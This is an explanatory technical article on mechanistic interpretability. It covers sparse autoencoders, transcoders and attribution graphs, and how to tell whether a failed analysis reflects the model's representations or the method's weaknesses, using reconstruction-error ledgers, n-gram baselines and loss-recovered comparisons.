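# Is it the model or the method? Telling representational limits from decoder limits in sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

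## What these methods do and the places where they can fail

Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing are techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's internal activity as a weighted sum of a few parts from a large learned set, in the hope that people can interpret each part. Circuit tracing links such parts into a graph that runs from the words of a prompt to the word the network predicts next. Both often fail. The sum may not match the original activity, a concept that researchers expected may have no part of its own, or the graph may break off where the explanation should continue.

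A failure of this sort can mean that the network's activity does not divide into the kind of parts the method looks for, or that it does but the method was too weak to find them. Researchers need a different theory of what networks contain in the first case and a better tool in the second. A failed analysis on its own rarely settles which it is, so researchers compare its results with those of trivial baselines that any method should beat, supervised probes that show how much there was to recover, or the same method with one component replaced.

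### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, each activation has 2,304 numbers. Each layer adds to the vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network within the layer, transforms the information at each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream.

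A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so reading these numbers one at a time explains little. Researchers usually look for directions in the space of activations instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to such directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) identifies two core claims in the hypothesis: a combination of concepts is the sum of their directions, and a concept's intensity is the scale of its direction in that sum. For example, an activation that encodes "plural" and "past tense" would contain a plural direction times one number plus a past-tense direction times another. The weak form of the hypothesis covers some concepts and the strong form covers all of them. The paper cites work that refutes the strong form for some models.

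*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that activations add up. The researchers added a vision model's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activation for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88).

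If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a vector of 2,304 numbers could represent at most 2,304 concepts. Superposition is the idea that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting these directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks that had to represent five input properties in two dimensions. When all five properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely present, it stored extra properties along directions that were no longer perpendicular. The overlap causes interference, which means that one active concept looks like faint activity of its neighbours. Interference stays low as long as few concepts are active together. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over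 to real networks.

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, put the combined assumption in a form that one can check. An activation $h$ of $n$ numbers satisfies it if

$$h \approx Dz = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

where there are far more directions than dimensions ($m \gg n$), any two of the directions, each of length one, are nearly perpendicular, and at most $k$ of the weights $z_j$ differ from zero, with $k$ far smaller than $m$. The matrix $D$ is the dictionary. The short list of active directions with their weights is the activation's sparse code.

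A representational limit is a failure that occurs because the activations are not sparse sums of directions, so it would remain for every method that looks for such sums. A decoder limit is a failure that a better dictionary, a better choice of codes or a better tracing procedure would fix. "Decoder" here means the whole method used to read the model.

Where the structure does exist, mathematics gives some reason for hope. Klindt and colleagues cite a compressed sensing result that the number of dimensions needed to recover $K$ active concepts out of $N$ grows only as $K \log(N/K)$. For a million concepts with a hundred active, that is about 920 dimensions, ignoring a constant factor. But the result assumes that the directions are known, whereas an interpretability researcher has to learn them from the activations.

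### From sparse autoencoders to attribution graphs

An SAE learns a dictionary and a way of using it at the same time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the baseline version as

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix with one row for each dictionary direction, adds a bias, and sets every negative result to zero, which is all that ReLU does. The right-hand formula sums the chosen directions into a reconstruction $\hat h$. Papers usually call $D$ the decoder matrix. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

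$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active directions and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also pulls every weight towards zero, including those of directions that belong in the code. Gao and colleagues therefore used a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active directions in advance, so they could drop the penalty and train on the squared error alone.

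Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million directions on GPT-4. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B, or 32 for every number in the activation, and let between 80 and 320 be active at a time. Each direction, together with the encoder row that activates it, is a proposed feature. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label such as "plural noun", but this does not show whether the model uses that direction.

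Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation. The SAE's encoder makes one fixed pass instead, and the loss from this shortcut is called the amortisation gap.

Researchers score the result in two main ways. The fraction of variance unexplained is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total squared deviation of the activations from their mean, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. For the second score, loss recovered, researchers replace $h$ with $\hat h$, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. The score is the share of predictive performance that remains, with a chosen baseline counted as zero, and it depends heavily on that baseline. With the 16-million-direction dictionary inserted, GPT-4 scored 98.2% against a baseline in which Gao and colleagues set the activation to zero,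 but its language-modelling loss matched that of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

An SAE describes one state of the model and leaves open how the next state arises from it. For that, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explored the transcoder: a wide, sparsely active layer trained to imitate an MLP. It reads what goes into the MLP and tries to reproduce what comes out. The training objective, as *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives it, has the same two terms as an SAE's, with the output of the MLP as the target:

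$$\|\hat y - \text{MLP}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built the tracing method in *Circuit Tracing* on a variant of this, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing all the MLPs with these transcoders gives a replacement model. The largest one they trained for an 18-layer test model picked the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts that excluded easy cases.

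To study a single prompt, circuit tracing adds the transcoders' errors back at every layer and position, and holds attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run. The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. The input to each feature, before its threshold, is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, so each contribution can be calculated exactly.

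The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate outputs and the errors. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activity of the source times the strength of the linear path between them. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, the prompt introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and opens a bracket with the letter N, which the model completes with DAG. The graph has three main paths to the output, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and pass through features that promote each word's first letter. An error node represents whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at one place. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a graph can show that an error influenced the answer but not what caused the error. Because a full graph may have millions of edges, a pruning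 step removes about nine nodes in ten, which loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

### A grammatical feature that nobody finds

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model tracks whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. She trains an SAE on one layer and runs it on pairs such as "the key to the cabinets" and "the keys to the cabinet". She looks for a feature that is active when the subject is plural and inactive when it is singular, regardless of the other noun, but the SAE has no such feature.

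In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) open their discussion of what SAEs can recover with a failed search for a grammatical distinction. They note that the failure could be due to the chosen representation, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoding procedure. Circuit tracing adds more places where the feature could be lost.

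The simplest possibility is that the model does not represent the distinction, at least not where the activations were read. The residual stream at a layer contains everything accumulated so far, while the attention and MLP outputs contain only what each component has just added. The subject's number might be represented at another layer, or only at the token where the model uses it to predict the verb form.

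The model might also represent the distinction in a shape that no short sum of directions captures. Lamsiyah and colleagues review work on concepts that occupy several dimensions together or lie along a continuous curve or surface. The sparsity assumption can also fail, because nearly every sentence has a singular or plural subject. This distinction may therefore be active almost everywhere, and a method that rewards rare activity is unlikely to give it a direction. A supervised probe could still find a distinction that even a well-trained SAE would miss.

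The remaining explanations are failures of the method. The dictionary may lack the direction because it has too few directions or because of the text the SAE was trained on. Sharkey and colleagues mention that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. Recovery also depends on how many features are assumed to be active. In a synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues that the survey reports, TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of 128 known directions when this number, $K$, was 20 and 23.4% when it was 50.

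A subtler fault is absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for "begins with e" stays off for the word "elephant" because the feature for "elephant" already carries that information. Similarly, a plural-subject feature might be inactive on "children" because a feature for that word includes the plural. A researcher who tests the plural-subject feature on "children" would then reject it. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent.

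Even when a dictionary contains the plural direction, the encoder may leave it inactive where it should be active, or assign its weight to a neighbouring direction. This can happen because the encoder has only one matrix multiplication and a threshold with which to select from tens of thousands of overlapping directions. In circuit tracing, an active feature can still be missing from the graph because pruning removed it, because its contribution was absorbed into an error node, or because it works by changing attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

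Lamsiyah and colleagues draw a practical rule from their comparison: test the suspected bottleneck, and keep the other conditions matched.

### A ledger for reconstruction error

For the SAE itself, part of this diagnosis is arithmetic. Fix the number of active directions $k$ and the size of the dictionary $m$, and take three measurements on the same activations. Let $E_{\text{SAE}}$ be the error of the SAE as trained. Let $E_D$ be the error of the same dictionary with the best possible code for every activation, and $E_{\min}$ the lowest error that any dictionary of that size can reach with its own best codes. Then

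$$E_{\text{SAE}} = E_{\min} + (E_D - E_{\min}) + (E_{\text{SAE}} - E_D)$$

The equation holds by construction, and none of its terms can be negative. $E_{\min}$ is the error that no dictionary can remove, the first bracket is the extra error from using this dictionary, and the second is the extra error from using this encoder. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| What reads the activations | Variance unexplained | Entry in the ledger |
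|---|---|---|
| The SAE's own encoder and dictionary | 0.15 | encoder: 0.15 − 0.11 = 0.04 |
| The best codes found, on the same dictionary | 0.11 | dictionary: 0.11 − 0.08 = 0.03 |
| The best dictionary found, with its best codes | 0.08 | remainder: 0.08 |

On these numbers, 0.07 of the 0.15 error, a little under half, comes from a decoder limit with a demonstrated fix. The cause of the remaining 0.08 is an open question.

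*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that replacing trained encoders with a greedy search for codes, which adds one direction at a time, cut reconstruction error by 15 to 25% on the same dictionaries. How much better codes help depends on the dictionary, however. In the synthetic tests of *Beyond SAEs* (2026), they helped a good deal on an accurate dictionary and much less on a poor one. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), which also varies one component while holding the other fixed, found that the dictionary was the larger problem and that better codes could not make up for wrong directions. A measurement of encoder error therefore applies only to the dictionary used in that measurement.

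Differences in sparsity or dictionary size can easily make the comparison unfair. Some SAEs spread their budget over a batch, so a difficult activation gets more than $k$ directions and an easy one fewer. A search limited to exactly $k$ directions per activation would be working under a different constraint. Counting active directions is also safer than adding up their weights, since doubling a direction's length and halving its weight changes the sum and nothing else. Dictionary size must also be held constant. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active direction, by having one direction for each possible activation, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

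Dividing by total variance can also mislead. In some models, a few massive activation values put up to 99.9% of the variance along one axis. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that an SAE can then explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that axis. A ledger on the usual scale would total 0.0004, making the SAE look almost flawless.

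The remainder is only an upper bound on the representational limit. Klindt and colleagues note that finding the best sparse code for an activation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proved the same for a close relative of the outer problem, finding the dictionary that represents given signals as sparsely as possible, and showed that even getting close to the optimum is hard. These are worst-case results, and real activations may be easier. Even so, a search that stops at 0.08 doesn't rule out reaching 0.05.

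The uncertainty affects the entries differently. The true best codes do at least as well as the best found, so the encoder's share is at least 0.04. By the same logic, the remainder is at most 0.08. The dictionary's share can move either way. If a stronger search brought the same dictionary down to 0.09, the entries in the invented ledger would be 0.06 for the encoder, 0.01 for the dictionary and 0.08 for the remainder. If someone then found a better dictionary at 0.05, they would be 0.06, 0.04 and 0.05.

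Gao and colleagues estimated such a floor for GPT-4. They fitted a curve to the error of TopK SAEs of many sizes, and the fit was substantially better when it included a constant term that extra directions do not remove. Their formula puts this term at $\exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \log k)$, or about 0.20 of the variance for $k = 32$ and 0.18 for $k = 128$. They had not expected a floor, and suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. But their footnote about infinitely wide dictionaries implies that the fitted floor cannot hold at every width. The estimate describes SAEs of practical sizes trained with one recipe, and it is unknown how much of the floor comes from GPT-4 itself.

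### Low error and the parts the model uses

Error measurements do not single out one dictionary, because quite different decompositions can reconstruct the activations about equally well, especially when concepts are correlated. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore distinguish four outcomes, none of which guarantees the others: whether a method recovers the structure that is there, whether a feature's description predicts its activity, whether the feature is part of the computation the model actually performs, and whether it is useful for some task.

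Researchers can measure the gap between how well an SAE reconstructs activations and how well it recovers the true directions only when they know those directions. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, made synthetic activations with 20 of them active on average, and gave four types of SAE a dictionary of exactly the right size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance. One of the three, BatchTopK, matched 3 of the 3,200 true directions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. The fourth type, TopK, matched 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers find in practice, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

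In this experiment, the true directions with their true weights rebuild every synthetic activation exactly, at the same average sparsity, so the representational limit is zero and all of the missing 29 to 33% is a decoder limit. Someone who saw only the reconstruction scores could have concluded instead that the data resist sparse decomposition. Lower error would not have been reliable evidence that the SAE had found the true features either. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes synthetic settings in which an SAE reconstructs with very low error while only a small minority of the true features get a closely aligned direction of their own.

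An SAE feature can match the direction of a true feature and still have no causal effect. In the toy models of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), 9% of the matching features were causally inert in an excellent SAE, and up to 77% were inert in a degraded one. Some of the inert features matched the true direction almost perfectly.

The natural way to check a feature is to edit it and watch the output. But replacing the activation with an altered reconstruction also removes the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat h$, which may change the output by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding $e$ back, so that only the change in the code affects the model. A successful edit can still mislead. They give a small example, based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues, of a model with three internal numbers whose output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces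 (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. Copying A's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ into B changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, the same as A's. The direction distinguishes the two inputs, and editing it changes the output. But the edit takes a difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and copies it into the second, which is zero for both inputs. It doesn't change the third number, which is what the model actually uses to distinguish A from B.

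## N-gram models as a lower reference

Suppose the researcher looking for grammatical number finds a feature that is active on "keys", "cabinets" and "children" and inactive on their singular forms. The feature may track number, or it may respond to a list of plural words regardless of the sentence, in which case a table of words could replace it. We can have a similar doubt about a replacement model that often predicts the right next token, because the last word or two are often enough to predict it.

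An n-gram model uses only counts of short token sequences, so its performance measures how well those counts alone predict text. Researchers can use it to check whether a feature responds to more than a short string of tokens, and whether a model rebuilt from features predicts text better than local statistics do.

### Counts, smoothing and back-off

An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next token from the $n-1$ tokens before it. A bigram model looks at one preceding token, a trigram model at two, and a unigram model at none, so it only has the overall frequency of each token. To estimate how likely "cabinet" is after "to the", a trigram model divides two counts from its training text:

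$$p(\text{cabinet} \mid \text{to the}) = \frac{\#\{\text{to the cabinet}\}}{\#\{\text{to the } *\}}$$

The star stands for any token. If "to the" occurs 10,000 times and "cabinet" follows it three times, the estimate is 0.0003.

Longer contexts carry more information, but most long sequences never occur in the training text, and the formula then gives a probability of zero. *A Comparison of Two Smoothing Methods for Word Bigram Models* points out that a sequence's absence from the training data is no reason to call it impossible. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a single zero also makes the average loss infinite and the model useless as a reference. Smoothing avoids this by moving a little probability from the sequences that occurred to those that did not.

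Back-off shortens the context until it appears in the counts. If "keys to the old" never occurs, the model uses "to the old", or "the old" if that is missing too. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) uses a simple version that takes the longest matching context up to a fixed length. This always produces a best guess for the next token, but it can give zero probability to the actual next token, so comparing losses also requires smoothing.

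### Features that respond to a single token

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, looked for n-gram features in a public SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. They ran the model on single tokens, each preceded only by the marker that opens a text, and recorded which features became active. At layer 8, 76% of the features activated on at least one of these tokens. They also tested the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. A minority of the features responded to none of the sequences, and these features seemed on inspection to have more interesting meanings.

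Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the pattern to the training data. In a large sample of web text, many short sequences occur over a million times more often than an arbitrary sequence of the same length. An SAE trained to minimise average squared error therefore reduces that error most by reconstructing common sequences well. In the three layers they checked, more frequent tokens had lower reconstruction error and needed fewer active features. The effect was weaker for token pairs.

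A dictionary full of token features is partly an accurate description of the activations, which are themselves largely local. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the last three tokens of a prompt were generally enough for GPT-2 to produce an activation pointing in nearly the same direction as the one from the full prompt, at every layer. In several models, including Gemma 2B, more than a fifth of the activations were closer to the activation of their last token alone than to that of any other token. However, two activations can point in nearly the same direction and still differ in a small component that matters. For example, whether a subject several words back is singular or plural might take up very little of the vector and still determine the form of the verb.

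Dooms and Wilhelm directly measured how much context a feature needs by taking the text on which it is most active and feeding the model longer and longer endings of that text. They recorded the shortest ending that activated the feature at all and the shortest that brought it to 90% of its maximum. Features in layer 5 generally needed less context to become active than features in layer 10.

The end of the phrase is the place to test the plural-subject feature. At "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet", the subject is three tokens back. A feature that is active there and inactive at the end of "the key to the cabinet" must be responding to something earlier than "to the cabinet". Adding adjectives before "cabinet" moves the subject further back, which rules out the explanation that the feature responds only to a longer string of final tokens. At "keys" itself, no test can distinguish a response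 to the word from a response to its being plural.

A feature that looks like a token detector may be a correct result, because models do represent the identity of some words and phrases, and a method should find those representations. Transcoders do this better than individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found transcoder features that responded to 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, compared with almost none for neurons. The n-gram comparison matters only when a researcher claims that a feature represents more than a word or phrase.

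### A lookup table beside the dictionary

If common tokens use up most of the dictionary, one remedy is to rebuild them some other way. Dooms and Wilhelm added a table with one learned vector $T_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and summed it with the usual reconstruction:

$$\hat h = Dz + b_{\text{pre}} + T_t$$

The encoder works as before and does not use the table. Each vector in the table starts as the activation the model produces for its token with no context, and is then trained along with the other parameters. For the word "cabinet", the table supplies what most occurrences have in common, so the sparse code only has to account for what the context adds, such as a plural subject.

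On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, these tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction error of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active directions. Fewer than 5% of their features were active on any single token. They also reached the ordinary SAEs' final error six to ten times faster during training. In Pythia-1.4B, a larger open model, inserting an ordinary SAE at layer 12 raised the loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for a tokenized one. At layer 20 the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%. Dooms and Wilhelm trained the Pythia SAEs only briefly, so those figures are preliminary.

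They then rated 20 features from each of several SAEs without knowing which SAE a feature came from. The scale ran from 1, for features that detect single tokens, to 5, for features with deep meaning. The average for TopK SAEs rose from 1.7 to 3.0 when they added the table. Consistency, a rating of how well each feature followed one pattern, also rose from 3.4 to 4.2. They call these ratings preliminary because the samples are small.

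The comparison isn't entirely fair to ordinary SAEs. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the table has about four times as many vectors as the dictionary's 12,288 directions. The count of active directions also omits the vector from the table. Including it would add about 3% to 30 active directions, far less than the 25% saving, but the table's extra parameters may account for some of the improvement. An ordinary SAE with as many extra directions would be a useful control.

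Even so, GPT-2 and its activations stayed the same, and changing only the method produced more features that depend on context. The shortage of such features in the ordinary SAEs was therefore at least partly a decoder limit. The ratings do not measure whether GPT-2 uses the new features in its own computation.

The table can also serve as a lower reference for reconstruction. This means setting the sparse code to zero, storing each token's average activation in the table, and measuring how much variance is left unexplained. If the table leaves 0.30 of the variance unexplained and an ordinary SAE leaves 0.15 (both figures are invented), the SAE explains 85% of the total variance but only halves the error of a table that ignores context.

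### Features that seem to track reasoning

Token features are easy to mistake for concept features when the token and the concept usually occur together. A common way to find a "reasoning feature" is to compare a model's feature activations on worked solutions with those on other text and keep the features that differ most. But worked solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "let", so this method would also keep a feature that only detects one of those words.

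In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding tokens to ordinary text. If a feature tracks reasoning, a few stray words should not activate it much. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary text. They then took three of the tokens that most activated each feature and put them at the start of ordinary text, throughout it or in place of random words. Other versions inserted two-token or three-token sequences, or a token along with the words that often precede it.

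They measured each feature's response as the change in its average activity divided by the spread of that activity, counting 0.8 or more as a large effect and 0.2 or more as at least a small one. Their main results cover 14 combinations, drawn from two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Across these combinations, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect, and between 45 and 90 showed at least a small one. Both of the lowest counts came from layer 22 of the larger Gemma model, on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

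Two details of the method raise these figures or make them look stronger than they are. The researchers classified each feature by its largest response to any of the insertion strategies, so a feature had several chances to count as token-driven. They also compared the altered text with the same text before the insertion, so a feature can show a large effect and still be less active than it is on real reasoning. However, the average responses (0.52 to 1.47) were about as large as the original differences between reasoning and ordinary text (0.68 to 1.04), so the inserted tokens could account for much of what had made these features look like reasoning features.

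Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features that had not responded to the insertions. They asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each feature detects, then to write ordinary text that activates it and paraphrases of reasoning text that do not. Gemini succeeded often enough that none of the 248 met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". The criteria are strict, however, and a model given up to ten rounds of attempts can probably find exceptions to most features, including useful ones, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. The study would be easier to interpret if it had also tested some features whose meaning is undisputed in the same way.

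Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why sparse methods might prefer the word to the reasoning. Suppose an activation during reasoning is

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector of length about one, spread evenly over $r$ other directions. The spread represents the many ways in which one can phrase or order the same argument. Now give the method a perfect dictionary that contains exactly these $r+1$ perpendicular directions. With the usual sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the best code shrinks every weight by $\lambda/2$ and sets any weight smaller than that to zero. The cue has all of its strength in one weight, $a$, and survives if $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. The reasoning component is split into $r$ weights of typical size $b/\sqrt{r}$, and these fall below the threshold as $r$ grows. The expected squared length of what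 the code keeps of this component is at most

$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\, \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{r}}{2b}$$

For example, with $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r = 100$, the code keeps 75% of the cue's strength. The other weights are typically about 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.25, and by the bound, less than 1.5% of the reasoning component's squared length remains.

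The dictionary in this example is correct, and the code is the best one for the objective. The activation contains all the information, and the same dictionary would recover it exactly without a sparsity penalty. But the activation can't be described with only a few directions, so this is a representational limit for sparse methods. No one has shown that real reasoning activations have this form. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments and acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many features or stored nonlinearly. Their results are evidence against the labels on individual features, but they don't settle whether the language models represent reasoning at all.

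### The baseline in loss recovered

For a whole model, the comparison with n-grams concerns predictions, and the usual score is loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{patched}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{baseline}}$ is the loss of the condition that scores zero. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) gives an equivalent formula that uses zero ablation (setting the activations to zero) as the baseline, and calls it a standard measure of autoencoder quality.

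To see how much the baseline matters, take an original loss of 3.0 and a patched loss of 3.4, in nats per token (all the losses in this table are invented):

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.0 | (11.0 − 3.4) / (11.0 − 3.0) | 95% |
| Bigram model | 5.5 | (5.5 − 3.4) / (5.5 − 3.0) | 84% |
| Longer n-gram model | 4.0 | (4.0 − 3.4) / (4.0 − 3.0) | 60% |

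The reconstruction is the same in every row. The first score is so high because its baseline loss of 11.0 is slightly worse than the loss of about 10.8 that a model would get by giving each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability. Against the 11.0 baseline, the longer n-gram model would score 87.5%, so a paper could report 87% of loss recovered for a reconstruction that predicts text less well than that n-gram model.

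Real measurements show the same problem with a different reference. Delisle and Tan inserted a single SAE into each of nine models, which raised the loss by between 0.08 and 0.24 nats. The largest increase was in Pythia-6.9B, from 2.97 to 3.20. Pythia-1.4B, which is about a fifth of the size, had a loss of 3.19 in the same test without an SAE. If zero ablation gave a loss of 11, the SAE in the larger model would score 97%. With the smaller model as the baseline, it would score slightly below zero. Because the score depends so much on the baseline, a paper that reports it should also give the losses.

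Zero ablation can be hard to beat in other places, because setting one MLP's output to zero leaves everything else in the residual stream and may raise the loss only slightly. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports an attempt to run part of a model from written explanations of its sparse features. This increased the loss by an amount statistically similar to setting the sparse MLP's output to zero, and the paper concludes that the explanations need more detail. Matching zero ablation is a clear failure because that baseline contains no information about the text. N-gram statistics account for a good deal of what language models do, so a result that only matches an n-gram model is harder to interpret.

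### How much of a model's behaviour n-grams reproduce

Nguyen measured this for a transformer with 160 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. He built rules from counts in the training text. For each recent token, a rule either keeps it, drops it or allows any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for instance, one rule uses the counts of what follows those exact words. Another pools the counts for "the", any word and "dog", including "the brown dog". For each token of 100 new stories, he picked the rule whose predicted distribution was closest to the transformer's and checked whether both gave the same most likely token. The table gives the percentage of tokens on which they agreed and the result for plain back-off.

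| Tokens of context | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all the rules | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| Best unbroken string of recent tokens | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Back-off, one fixed rule | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |

With a slightly different measure of closeness, the best rules agreed with the transformer on 79% of tokens. For a larger transformer on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

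These percentages overstate what an n-gram model can do on its own. With seven tokens of context there are 378 distinct rules, and Nguyen chose among them after seeing the transformer's answer, so some matches will be due to chance. He says the result describes the predictions but does not explain why a given rule fits in a given place. Back-off doesn't use the transformer's answer, so its 56.7% is the fairer figure for a lower reference.

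It is still high enough to matter for circuit tracing, where the largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built agreed with the original on 50% of prompts. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the models and texts differ and excluding easy cases probably removed many tokens that an n-gram model would get right. But 50% agreement could be impressive or trivial, depending on how often an n-gram model agrees with the original on the same prompts.

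Larger models differ more from the n-gram reference. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied 1,418 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They predicted the log-probability each snapshot gave to a word from three quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability with back-off, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. The variance explained by the three together peaked early in training, at between 86% and 98%. It then declined, most in the largest models, but never fell below 50% after the first steps of training.

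Explaining half of the variance in a model's log-probabilities does not mean matching half of its performance. Much of that variance arises because some words are common and others rare, which any reasonable model of English will reflect. Two models' log-probabilities can therefore correlate well even when their losses are very different. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the largest models rely increasingly on more complex cues late in training, when they also begin to do better than smaller models on standard tests. An n-gram reference is therefore more useful for tracing work on these models than on a small model trained on children's stories, which may have only a small lead over the n-gram model.

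Some of the n-gram behaviour comes from identifiable parts of the network. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) located small sets of parameters that predict the next token from the current one. Removing such a set badly damaged the model's predictions and left it repeating a single frequent token, while removing a random set of the same size had almost no effect. So a tracing method that finds only bigram circuits may have found a real and important part of the model but missed the rest.

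### How to read a tie with an n-gram model

No published study seems to have scored a transcoder replacement model against n-gram models on the same tokens, though the test would not be difficult. The replacement model has to run without the error corrections used for attribution graphs, since with them it matches the original exactly. The n-gram counts should come from the original model's training text, or from a similar corpus if that text isn't public. Michaelov and colleagues used infini-gram, a search tool that counts how often any word sequence occurs in a large corpus, and removed test sentences that occurred in the training data so that the n-gram model couldn't look up the answer. The researcher then records the loss of the original model, the replacement model and several smoothed n-gram models on every token.

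Averages are not enough for this purpose. Return to the invented losses above, where the original averages 3.0 and the longer n-gram model 4.0, and suppose that half of the tokens depend only on nearby words while the other half depend on something further back. Two replacement models, A and B, both tie with the n-gram model on average:

| System | Local tokens | Distant tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
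| Original model | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| N-gram model | 2.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Replacement A | 2.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Replacement B | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

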